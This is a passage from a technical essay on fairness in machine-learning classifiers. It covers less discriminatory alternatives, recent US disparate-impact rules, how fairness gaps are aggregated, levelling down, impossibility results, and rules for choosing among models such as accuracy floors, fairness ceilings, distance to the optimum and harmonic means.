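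Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple way to find such models on the Adult dataset without using a debiasing method. They trained up to 100 random forests (combinations of many decision trees), each on a random sample of the training data with repeats allowed. They then used separate evaluation data to choose the model with the smallest difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. On test data, this difference shrank on average as the number of models grew, and the models' usefulness did not fall.

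There is a limit to what multiplicity can achieve. Laufer and colleagues measure a classifier's usefulness to a firm as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates over everyone and λ is the relative cost of false positives. They prove that a classifier with no demographic parity gap and at least the same usefulness exists if, and only if, the original classifier's U is no higher than

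U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of actual positives and negatives, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of positives in each group, where b₁ is larger. The proof allows classifiers to make some decisions at random.

The lender has 100 applicants in each group, and 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 repaid. With λ = 1, U* is 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90% because equal numbers of applicants repaid and defaulted overall. A perfect classifier would approve 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2, and rejecting 20 of those 60 equalises the approval rates at the expense of 20 mistakes among 200 people. The lender's actual classifier has a U of 0.82 − 0.19 = 0.63, which is below U*, so an equally useful classifier with no gap in approvals must exist.

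The theorem assumes that whoever assigns the decisions knows exactly who will repay, so it doesn't show that a model could learn those decisions from an application form. It is useful because it answers the claim that the gap is mathematically unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues conclude that this claim holds only at accuracies real classifiers seldom reach.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

US disparate impact law also raises the question of how much accuracy a firm may have to give up. If a firm defends a practice, such as a credit-scoring model, as a business necessity, the plaintiff can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, one that would meet the firm's need equally well with less disparity.

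Taken literally, "equally well" means a floor of 100% of the original model's accuracy. Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one with a reasonable prospect of being at least as accurate as the original and having significantly lower disparity. Every debiased model in the invented pool would fail this definition, including model A, which cuts the gap from 18 points to 14 and is only half a point less accurate than the vanilla model.

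Researchers have proposed other versions of the limit. According to Laufer and colleagues, a method by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun searches for less discriminatory linear classifiers on a fixed dataset while limiting both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. Its statistical test starts by assuming that no such alternative exists, so anyone who claims that one does needs enough data to reject that assumption. Its definition also includes an alternative that is more accurate for one group and otherwise no worse, even if it is no fairer.

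A court would struggle to check any of these floors. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it can't measure its model's accuracy on everyone the model has assessed. Laufer and colleagues show that testing accuracy on the old data and disparity on the new applicants isn't enough. If no two applicants are identical, a rule could approve exactly those who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but it would be useless to the lender. For this reason, their definition relies on how a court could reasonably expect a model to perform, and they want the court to consider whether the plaintiff's model is much more complex than the firm's.

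Firms might also object that they can't search every possible model. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But they also give an efficient way to get as close as desired to the least discriminatory classifier when the firm knows the whole population. If a plaintiff's alternative has to be better by some minimum amount, a firm that gets within that amount of the least discriminatory classifier is safe.

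### US law in late 2026

The federal government has moved away from this doctrine since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on disparate-impact liability. The order requires all agencies to give enforcement of this liability low priority and to review pending cases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical analysis by a civil rights coalition, lists among the agencies covered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on hiring.

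An executive order can't repeal a statute, so rejected job applicants can still sue for disparate impact, though they can expect less help from federal agencies. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress added them to Title VII, the employment statute, in 1991. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, outlines this history.

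Lending rules have changed more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the main regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. For nearly 50 years, that regulation said a lender's practices could be unlawful because of their effects. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removes this "effects test" and states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability.

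The CFPB argued that the Act, unlike the statutes on employment and housing, has no wording about the effects of a practice. It also feared that lenders would take race or sex into account to avoid liability, or hold back from new and cheaper methods. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report that says courts may look at effects, and to the difficulty of proving intent when a lender uses an automated model to decide. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments came from individuals, and a majority of all comments opposed the change.

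The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Two advocacy groups and two firms that test lending models for bias had already sued to overturn it, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend it during the case. Both sides are scheduled to file arguments until 12 January 2027. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims, so a court could still read the statute differently from the CFPB.

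Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims over mortgages, because the Supreme Court has upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that states such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict anti-discrimination rules. But for a car loan or a credit card in a state without such rules, a lender now has much less legal reason to look for a fairer model. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the two testing firms told the court they expect less demand for their services.

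### Strict or loose

One argument for a strict floor is that it limits how many people the model gets wrong. In the invented pool, moving from the vanilla model to model C means four more mistakes per 100 people, and some of them may fall on the group that the change is supposed to help. Multiplicity strengthens the case for a strict floor, because if a developer can find fairer models with almost no loss of accuracy, a strict floor makes the developer look for them first. Under a loose floor, the selection rule will choose a much less accurate model even if it narrows the gap only slightly more. A strict floor may also be easier to get a company to adopt, since Cruz and colleagues observe that most companies are unsure what reducing bias will cost them.

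A loose floor has advantages when the gap comes from real differences in the data. Suppose the lender had a perfect classifier, with approval rates of 60% and 40%. Each mistaken rejection in group 1 narrows the gap by one point and lowers accuracy by half a point. A 95% floor permits ten such mistakes and leaves a gap of at least 10 points, while a 90% floor permits 20 and can close the gap. Anyone who wants equal approval rates has to accept the looser floor, but someone who cares about equal opportunity has no reason to, because the perfect classifier already approves every creditworthy applicant.

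The other argument for a loose floor is that accuracy measures agreement with the recorded answers, which may be a poor guide to what the decision-maker wants to know. For example, an employer's records might show whom past managers promoted, and those managers may have been biased. A model that reproduces their decisions will score well, while a fairer model may lose accuracy precisely because it disagrees with them, in which case a strict floor would preserve the bias. Laufer and colleagues note that plaintiffs can challenge a firm's data or its choice of what to predict, separately from any search for a better model. If that challenge is sound, it is better to correct the records or the target before setting a floor, because a looser floor also admits models that are simply worse at the task.

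## What the fairness gap measures, and what minimising it can hide

Once a model has passed the floor, its selection depends only on its fairness gap. With two groups and one rate, the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. UTKFace has four ethnic groups and three age bands, so a model has twelve rates, which researchers can combine into one number in many ways. Their choice can change which model is selected. Any such number shrinks whether the worse-served group gains or the better-served group loses, so researchers can't tell from the gap alone which happened.

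### From a table of rates to one number

Han and colleagues put the rates in a table with a row for each class and a column for each group. They reduce the table by first combining the groups within each row and then combining the rows.

A researcher first has to choose whether to measure each group by a score, a gap or a ratio. The score is the group's rate, the gap is the absolute difference between that rate and the average over groups, and the ratio is the rate divided by that average. The hypothetical lender's classifier has true positive rates of 90% and 70%, so the average is 80% and each group has a gap of 10 points. The equal opportunity gap in the first section was 20 points because it subtracts one group's rate from the other's. Two papers could therefore report gaps of 10 and 20 points for the same model.

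Ratios are useful for comparing low rates. Rates of 10% and 5% differ by five points, as do 90% and 85%, but in the first case one group gets a "yes" twice as often as the other. The 80% rule for disparate impact requires the ratio of the lower rate to the higher to be at least 0.8. The lender approves 37% of one group and 64% of the other, a ratio of 0.58.

Han and colleagues describe most ways of combining the numbers with one formula, the generalised mean:

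M_p(v₁, …, vₙ) = ((v₁^p + … + vₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much the largest values count. For gaps of 1, 3, 4 and 12 points, the results are:

| Exponent p | Usual name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | minimum | 1 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 2.4 |
| 1 | ordinary average | 5 |
| 2 | quadratic mean | 6.5 |
| 5 | | 9.1 |
| +∞ | maximum | 12 |

At p = 1, a one-point cut in any of the four gaps lowers the result by the same amount. At p = 2, a small cut in the 12-point gap lowers the result four times as much as the same cut in the 3-point gap. At p = +∞, the result depends only on the 12-point gap.

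When higher scores are better, a negative exponent p makes the generalised mean give more weight to the lowest scores. A public competition on detecting toxic comments used p = −5. Four groups scoring 90, 90, 90 and 60 have an ordinary average of 82.5, but their generalised mean at p = −5 is about 74.

In their experiments, Han and colleagues average the gaps over groups and take the quadratic mean over classes, which gives more weight to the less fair classes. Many other researchers count only the "yes" class in yes-or-no tasks. Han and colleagues ask authors to state and justify the unit and both aggregation functions, because a reader can't recover them from the final figure.

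### The largest gap or the average gap

Jung, Chun and Moon report both the largest accuracy gap between groups in any class and the average of each class's largest gap. They select models by the largest gap, while the later FairDRO paper selects them by the average.

The two can disagree about which model is fairer. Here are two invented models for a task with three classes, with the percentage of cases that each gets right:

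| Class | Model P: group 1 | Group 2 | Gap | Model Q: group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 90 | 88 | 2 | 88 | 79 | 9 |
| 20 to 40 | 84 | 80 | 4 | 86 | 77 | 9 |
| Over 40 | 85 | 70 | 15 | 88 | 79 | 9 |

Both models have a balanced accuracy of 82.8%, so either both meet a given floor or neither does. A researcher who minimises the average gap picks P (7 points against Q's 9), whose errors fall heavily on people over 40 in group 2. Minimising the largest gap leads to Q instead (9 points against P's 15), although Q is less fair than P in two of the three classes. The quadratic mean of the gaps is almost the same for both models, at 9.04 for P and 9.00 for Q.

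On real data, the choice between the largest gap and the average gap can change how large an improvement looks. In Jung, Chun and Moon's results on UTKFace, the debiasing method MFD cut the largest gap from 39 points to 25, a reduction of 36%, but cut the average only from 20.2 to 16.7, or 17%. Neither measure alone shows that MFD made the worst age band much fairer but the other two slightly less fair on average. The mean of those two gaps rose from 10.8 points in the vanilla model to 12.5 with MFD, which can be calculated by tripling the average gap, subtracting the largest and halving the remainder.

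If unequal treatment in even one class could cause serious harm, the largest gap is the better measure. But it depends on a single comparison between two groups in one class, which may contain few people. The average gap is steadier, but a model with many classes can have a low average and still treat groups very unequally in one class.

### Levelling down

Suppose a model finds 90% of the actual positives in group 1 and 80% in group 2, and a debiased model finds 78% in both. The gap is gone, but both groups are worse off, including group 2, which the change was supposed to help. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off is called levelling down. In the strict sense of the term, it also means that nobody gains.

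An accuracy floor doesn't prevent levelling down. If the groups are equal in size, half of each group are actual positives, and both models classify 85% of actual negatives correctly, accuracy falls from 85% to 81.5%. That is 95.9% of the original accuracy, so the levelled-down model passes a floor set at 95% of the original. If the candidate pool also contains a model with true positive rates of 88% and 84%, the rule rejects it because its gap is 4 points, even though it is better for both groups than the selected model.

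The floor limits how far the true positive rates can fall. In this example, a 95% floor lets both drop to 76.5% but no further, if the model still classifies 85% of negatives correctly. The limit is much looser when positives are rare. If only 10% of people are positives, as might happen in a screening programme, the same floor on standard accuracy lets both rates drop to 42.5%. A floor on balanced accuracy would keep the limit at 76.5%, however rare positives are.

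Training can favour levelling down because lowering the higher rate is easier than raising the lower one. To raise the lower rate, a model has to become better at recognising positives in that group or accept more false positives there, whereas to reduce the higher rate it only has to reject some people it had correctly accepted.

### Who paid for FairDRO's smaller gap

Jung and colleagues report worst-group accuracy for each simplified version of FairDRO they test, which makes it possible to check for levelling down. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the combination of class and group where it is least accurate. The tests also include Group DRO, an existing method that trains the model to reduce its error on that combination.

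| Dataset | Vanilla: gap | Worst-group accuracy | Group DRO: gap | Worst-group accuracy | FairDRO: gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.83 | 76.86 | 6.18 | 78.62 | 1.99 | 75.60 |
| COMPAS | 14.51 | 50.78 | 6.68 | 57.57 | 5.20 | 53.91 |
| UTKFace | 19.42 | 61.00 | 18.17 | 61.00 | 14.25 | 65.75 |
| CivilComments | 12.24 | 61.26 | 12.63 | 69.72 | 7.07 | 62.85 |

On Adult, FairDRO cuts the gap by 71%, but the worst-served combination loses 1.3 points of accuracy. Group DRO raises that combination's accuracy by 1.8 points and barely changes the gap. On CivilComments, Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 8.5 points but the gap grows slightly, so the result counts as worse under a rule based only on the gap.

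FairDRO does not always level down. On COMPAS, it improves both measures over the vanilla model, although Group DRO helps the worst-served combination more. On UTKFace, FairDRO beats Group DRO on both measures.

The published averages can say more about who gained and who lost. When there are two groups, the lower of two accuracies equals their average minus half their difference, and the higher equals the average plus half the difference. Averaged over classes, this gives

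worse-served accuracy = A − D/2, better-served accuracy = A + D/2

where A is balanced accuracy and D is the average gap. "Worse-served" means the group with the lower accuracy in each class, so it can be women in one class and men in the other. Applying the formulas to the selected models gives:

| Dataset | Model | Worse-served | Better-served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Vanilla | 78.5 | 85.4 |
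| Adult | FairDRO | 78.2 | 80.2 |
| COMPAS | Vanilla | 56.0 | 70.5 |
| COMPAS | FairDRO | 59.4 | 64.6 |
| CelebA | Vanilla | 78.7 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | PL | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| CelebA | FairDRO | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| CelebA | MFD | 88.8 | 93.2 |

On Adult, FairDRO narrows the gap almost entirely by lowering accuracy on the better-served side, by about five points. Accuracy on the worse-served side barely changes. The other methods in the FairDRO comparison don't improve it much either, and by the same formula it never rises above 78.8%. On COMPAS, the worse-served side gains 3.3 points and the better-served side loses 6.

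CelebA is the most awkward case for the selection rule. PL ranks first there, but MFD is more accurate on both sides, by about six points on the worse-served side and about nine on the better-served side, so it is hard to see whom PL's smaller gap benefits.

The rule can also choose badly between versions of the same method. Jung and colleagues tested FairDRO without the negative weights that penalise well-served groups. On CivilComments, this version has a gap of 7.89 points and a worst-group accuracy of 67.24%, against 7.07 points and 62.85% for the full method. The rule selects the full method, which narrows the gap by 0.8 points but lowers worst-group accuracy by 4.4 points.

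### How often it happens

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies that found levelling down in image and text tasks. Zietlow and colleagues found that debiasing methods for images worsened performance for every group, most of all for the privileged one. Maheshwari and colleagues found that when methods for images and text considered several protected attributes at once, they harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

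Chen and colleagues then tested eight methods on 44 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income or credit risk, and found instead that disadvantaged groups usually gained and privileged groups usually lost. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by a large amount in 22% to 88% of tasks, and the privileged group's fell by a large amount in 25% to 63%. Methods that improved fairness more tended to produce larger gains and losses.

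This doesn't contradict the result for Adult above, because the measures differ. Chen and colleagues measure how often a group gets the favourable answer, both overall and among people who merit it. A method can raise both rates for women by predicting "high income" for more of them, but it will also misclassify more women who have low incomes. The gap in the FairDRO paper includes those mistakes as well. Whether a group has gained therefore depends on what the prediction is used for. In lending, for example, creditworthy applicants benefit from a higher true positive rate, but an applicant who receives a loan and then defaults may not benefit from having received it.

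Chen and colleagues also tried applying their strongest method only to the disadvantaged groups. This preserved the privileged groups' benefits, kept overall accuracy similar, and raised the share of people who got the favourable answer by only 0.01 on average. The approach requires knowing each person's group when making the decision and treating people differently because of it, which anti-discrimination law may not allow.

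Levelling down can also be built into a fairness criterion. Lowering a classifier's score threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate, and how much each rises depends on how well the classifier predicts for the group. Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same across groups, so the two groups can only share a pair of rates that is achievable for both. Suppose that at a false positive rate of 20% the model can reach a true positive rate of 90% in group 1 but only 75% in group 2. At that false positive rate, group 1's true positive rate has to come down to 75%.

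*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) measured this effect for threshold optimisation, which adjusts each group's decision threshold after training. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for every combination in the analysis, so an audit could record a real improvement in fairness while the model became worse for everyone. Across all the methods, the rate of such hidden losses was 69.9%, compared with 55.0% for pairs of ordinarily trained models that differed only in their random seed. Threshold optimisation accounted for almost all of the difference, so the study provides strong evidence against that method but only weak evidence against the others.

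Meta's advertising system is a real-world example. Under a legal settlement, Meta had to reduce differences in who sees certain advertisements, including those for opportunities such as jobs. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the resulting system with real advertisements. The differences covered by the settlement shrank, but the advertisements cost more to run, so fewer people saw them. The settlement's targets don't require the total audience to stay the same, so Meta can meet them by showing opportunities to fewer people.

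### Whether equality can justify the loss

Temkin, in *Egalitarianism Defended*, credits Derek Parfit with naming the "levelling down objection" to egalitarianism in a 1991 lecture. If equality is good in itself, then lowering two groups' rates from 90% and 80% to 78% each makes things better in at least one respect, even though it benefits nobody. Critics think this is absurd and conclude that equality has no value in itself.

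An egalitarian can answer that equality is one value among several, so the change may be better in one respect and still worse overall. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the accuracy-floor rule. Above the floor, the rule gives the gap absolute priority, so even a small gain in equality outweighs any loss to both groups.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) make this criticism of the whole field in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that researchers have adopted strict egalitarianism by default, because researchers usually define fairness as shrinking gaps between groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible. In their main example, a cancer screening model misses more cancers in one group, and a developer can close the gap by making it miss more in the other, which helps no patient. They demonstrate this levelling down with two widely used software toolkits,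 Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and propose requiring a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints from non-comparative ones. Before levelling down, a patient in the worse-served group can make the comparative complaint that the model detects cancer less reliably for them than for others. Levelling down removes the grounds for that complaint, but the patient's non-comparative complaint, that the model is too likely to miss their cancer, remains as strong as before.

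Courts have sometimes accepted levelling down. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court let Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. English courts have been less willing to accept equal losses as a defence. In 2017, the Court of Appeal ruled that a mixed school had discriminated by separating boys from girls, although both lost the same chance to mix. The court considered what each pupil had lost because of their sex, whereas a fairness gap compares only the totals for each group.

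The case for accepting a loss is strongest when places are limited. If an employer will interview only ten people, a model that is better at spotting good candidates in group 1 harms good candidates in group 2, because it gives their places to someone else. Lowering group 1's rate then frees places for group 2. Cancer screening is different, because finding one patient's tumour takes nothing from another patient, at least while the clinic has capacity. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider scarcity and entrenched advantage as possible justifications, but conclude that researchers rarely measure or report the information needed to rely on either.

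Scarcity justifies taking something from one group only if another group receives it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows why this condition matters in simulations of an advertising platform. When other advertisers competed strongly for the same users, requiring equal treatment led to levelling down. Levelling down disappeared when the simulation held the total number of views at its original level, because views lost by one group had to go to another.

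O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that we can't say where equality matters until we explain how inequality is bad. If unequal error rates are bad because they mark one group as inferior, for example, closing the gap could be worth some loss of accuracy even if it transfers no places. The public may not share this view when a model predicts better for one group. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) surveyed people about models whose accuracy differed by 10% between two races. On average, respondents gave the highest fairness rating to the option that matched each group's own performance.

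### Fairness measures outside the selection

A model with a small gap on one measure can have a large gap on another. The two lender classifiers from earlier sections are both 81.5% accurate. The table compares them on four measures, including precision, the share of approved applicants who repay:

| Difference between groups | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 20 points | 0 |
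| False positive rate | 10 points | 3.3 points |
| Approval rate | 27 points | 11 points |
| Precision | 8.7 points | 15.6 points |

The second classifier is fairer on the first three measures and less fair on the fourth. Someone who gets a "yes" from it has an 86% chance of repaying if they are in group 1 and a 71% chance if they are in group 2.

Conflicts of this kind are partly unavoidable. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of people who repay in each group, and suppose a classifier satisfies equalised odds, with true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups. The approval rate in a group is then pt + (1 − p)f, and the difference between the groups is

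(p₁ − p₂) × (t − f)

If the groups repay at different rates, the gap in approval rates is zero only when t equals f, meaning the classifier approves defaulters as readily as people who repay. A useful classifier therefore can't satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity. Precision, pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), also differs between the groups unless f is zero. With t = 80%, f = 20% and the lender's repayment rates of 60% and 40%, precision is 86% in the first group and 73% in the second.

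For classifiers that produce scores, the counterpart of equal precision is calibration across groups, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) call this predictive rate parity in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. No classifier can satisfy both predictive rate parity and equalised odds, except in special cases such as equal shares of positives in each group or perfect prediction.

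This conflict was central to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict re-offending. As *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recounts, critics objected that its false positive rate was higher for black offenders than for white ones. Others replied that fairness requires calibration as well, or instead. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because a calibrated tool can still have unequal false positive rates.

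The impossibility results apply to exact equality, but a developer may accept small gaps on every measure. Hsu and colleagues built a method that moves some people from one score band to another while keeping demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive rate parity within chosen limits. In their experiments, it improved all three with little loss of performance. The size of the limits matters because, as they note, an earlier proof showed that equalised odds and predictive rate parity can both hold approximately only if the groups have nearly equal shares of positives or the predictions are nearly perfect.

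Even closely related measures can rank methods differently. On UTKFace, Jung and colleagues selected models by the average accuracy gap and also reported an equalised odds gap, which compares how often each group receives every possible answer, right or wrong. FairDRO leads MFD by 1.8 points on the average accuracy gap but by only 0.02 on the equalised odds gap, far less than the variation between training runs. The reweighting method RW ranks seventh of eight models on the average accuracy gap and third on the equalised odds gap.

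A fairness gap also covers only the groups the researcher chose to compare. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing bias on one protected attribute increased it on others. A lender who selects the model with the smallest gap between men and women may therefore choose one with a larger gap between older and younger applicants, and will not know without measuring that gap too.

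## Other selection rules and what they pick

A researcher who has chosen which fairness gap to measure can still select models by many rules other than the accuracy floor. These rules differ in how many points the gap must shrink to make up for each point of accuracy lost. With an accuracy floor, the required reduction is zero above the floor, and no reduction is large enough below it. Most other rules require an amount between these extremes, often one that the researcher never consciously chose.

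In the invented pool, each step along the trade-off curve is a worse bargain than the last:

| Step (accuracy, gap) | Accuracy lost | Gap closed | Gap closed per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (84%, 18) to A (83.5%, 14) | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| A to B (82%, 9) | 1.5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| B to C (80%, 6) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C to D (77%, 3) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D to E (60%, 0) | 17 | 3 | 0.2 |

A rule with a constant price of 2 would go as far as B and stop there.

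### Accuracy alone, or the gap alone

The simplest rule selects the most accurate candidate, which here is the vanilla model. It excludes even model A, which has the best trade-off in the table. Han and colleagues list several fairness papers that chose models by highest accuracy or lowest loss. Choosing this way can sacrifice a lot of fairness for a little accuracy. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) reports that, among thousands of models trained on Adult, one was 0.8% less accurate than the most accurate model and 44.8% fairer. The rule also works poorly for comparing debiasing methods. A method is usually most accurate at its weakest setting, so the models being compared are near-copies of the vanilla model.

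With no accuracy floor, the model with the smallest gap is E. This shows how far a method can close the gap, but not which model to use.

### A ceiling on the gap

A fairness ceiling turns the accuracy-floor rule around. It sets the largest acceptable gap, ε, and takes the most accurate model within it:

maximise accuracy(m) over all m in C, subject to gap(m) ≤ ε

A ceiling of 10 points on the gap selects B, and a ceiling of 5 selects D. Once a model is under the ceiling, shrinking its gap further gives it no advantage in the selection.

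Maximizing accuracy under a fairness ceiling suits cases where a law or policy already limits the gap. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2021) gives the 80% rule for disparate impact as an example. This form of rule remains common. In *FairAgent* (2025), the user states a fairness requirement and the software searches for the most accurate model that meets it. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) applies a ceiling to the demographic parity gap. In theory, the best classifier under that ceiling raises the decision threshold for one group and lowers it for the other, by the smallest shift that brings the gap under the limit.

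A ceiling doesn't limit the loss of accuracy. A constant classifier passes every ceiling, so a strict ceiling can select a useless model. A ceiling of 2 points picks E in the invented pool. Perrone and colleagues tested a ceiling of 5 points on the demographic parity gap on Adult. In an example run, a random search over settings for random forests found no passing model more accurate than always predicting the larger class, which is about 76% accurate. With a ceiling of 10 points, their best model from adversarial debiasing had an error of 23.7%, about the same as that constant classifier. Results reported under a ceiling should therefore include the constant classifier's accuracy.

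### Distance to the optimum

Distance to the optimum (DTO) needs neither a floor nor a ceiling. It measures how far each model is from an ideal point, which researchers also call the utopia point because usually no real model reaches it. With A* for the ideal accuracy and an ideal gap of zero,

DTO(m) = √((A* − accuracy(m))² + gap(m)²)

The rule picks the model with the smallest distance. Shen and colleagues trace the idea to multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several conflicting goals, and cite a 1971 paper by Salukvadze. Han, Baldwin and Cohn brought the rule into fairness research in *Balancing out Bias*.

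DTO always picks a model on the trade-off curve, provided that no candidate is better than the ideal point on either measure. If one model beats another on accuracy or gap and is at least as good on the other measure, one of its terms under the square root is smaller and the other is no larger, so it is closer to the ideal point.

Which model on the curve is closest depends on where the ideal point is:

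| Model | Distance from 100% accuracy, zero gap | Distance from 84% accuracy, zero gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 24.1 | 18.0 |
| A | 21.6 | 14.0 |
| B | **20.1** | 9.2 |
| C | 20.9 | **7.2** |
| D | 23.2 | 7.6 |
| E | 40.0 | 24.0 |

DTO picks B when measured from perfect accuracy, but C when measured from the vanilla model's accuracy of 84%. Giving up a little accuracy improves DTO only if, for each point lost, the gap falls by more than the model's accuracy shortfall divided by its gap. At B, the gap is 9 points and the shortfall from 100% is 18, so the gap must fall by more than 2 points per point of accuracy lost. Moving to C reduces it by only 1.5, so DTO picks B. Measured from 84%, B's shortfall is only 2 points and the required reduction is about 0.2, so DTO picks C.

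A lemma in *Fair Enough* states that if two models are equally far from one ideal point, moving that point to a higher accuracy favours the more accurate model. If the ideal accuracy rises by b points, the squared distance of a model with a shortfall of a and a gap of g rises from a² + g² to (a + b)² + g², an increase of b² + 2ab. The b² term is the same for every model, but 2ab grows with the shortfall. Moving the ideal from 84% to 100% makes b equal to 16, so 2ab adds 64 to B's squared distance and 128 to C's, which is enough to put B ahead.

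Han and colleagues consider the vanilla model's accuracy a sensible ideal because most debiasing methods can match it at their weakest setting, but they use 100% in their own comparison table. *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) also uses 100%. *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) and *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) instead use the best accuracy and the best fairness found anywhere in the comparison. Adding a competing method can then change which model the rule picks for an existing method. In the invented comparison, adding a competing model with 95% accuracy would raise the ideal accuracy from 84% to 95% and switch the choice from C to B.

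If the ideal point is set at the vanilla model's accuracy, a debiasing method that exceeds that accuracy is penalized for the improvement. In the FairDRO paper's CelebA results, the vanilla model has an accuracy of 85.8%. The debiasing method MFD has a balanced accuracy of 91.0% and a gap of 4.4 points, while PL has an accuracy of 83.23% and a gap of 1.46 points. With the ideal accuracy set at 85.8%, MFD's extra five points count as distance, so it is 6.8 from the ideal and PL is only 3.0. With the ideal accuracy set at 100%, MFD is closer, at 10.0 against 16.8 for PL. A researcher can avoid this problem by setting the ideal accuracy at or above the best in the pool.

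DTO also treats a point of accuracy and a point of the gap as equal units. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) repeats the general advice to rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1, and notes that most papers on tuning ignore scaling or handle it ad hoc.

Rescaling each measure by its span can let a model that nobody would use change the choice between two plausible ones. In the invented pool, accuracy spans 24 points and the gap spans 18. After each measure is divided by its span, D is the closest model to 84% accuracy and zero gap. Removing E, which nobody would use, reduces the spans to 7 and 15 points and makes B the closest. Using fixed scales, set before the experiment, prevents this.

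Researchers also use DTO at other stages. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, used it to decide when to stop training, then used accuracy floors to choose the final models. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* computes DTO with each group's accuracy on its own axis and uses it to choose the baseline for a no-harm test.

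### Harmonic means and weighted sums

Another approach is to combine accuracy and fairness into an average. Kuzmin and colleagues report the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

harmonic mean = 2 × accuracy × (100 − gap) / (accuracy + 100 − gap)

The harmonic mean of accuracy and (100 − gap) picks C from the invented pool with a score of 86.4, narrowly ahead of B (86.3) and D (85.9). Under this rule, one point of accuracy is worth ((100 − gap) / accuracy)² points of gap, so accuracy counts for more than the gap whenever it is lower than 100 − gap. At B, a point of accuracy is worth 1.2 points of gap, compared with 2 under DTO measured from 100%.

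The harmonic mean and DTO can rank methods differently on real data. Kuzmin and colleagues tested debiasing methods on a balanced version of a two-profession subset of Bias in Bios. An adversarial method, DAdv, was one point less accurate than a data-balancing method, BTJ (91.9% against 92.9%), but 1.6 points fairer (98.0 against 96.4). The harmonic mean ranks DAdv first (94.9 against 94.6), while DTO, where lower is better, ranks BTJ first (8.0 against 8.4). Both margins are smaller than the variation between training runs, so neither is good evidence that one method is better.

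The harmonic mean has no parameter to set, which is convenient but leaves no way to specify how much accuracy matters. It can also favour a constant classifier on imbalanced data. If 90% of cases belong to one class, always predicting that class gives 90% accuracy, no gap and a score of 94.7. A model with 91% accuracy and an 8-point gap scores only 91.5. DTO measured from 100% also favours the constant classifier, which has a distance of 10, compared with 12 for the other model.

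A weighted sum makes the price explicit:

score(m) = α × accuracy(m) + (1 − α) × (100 − gap(m))

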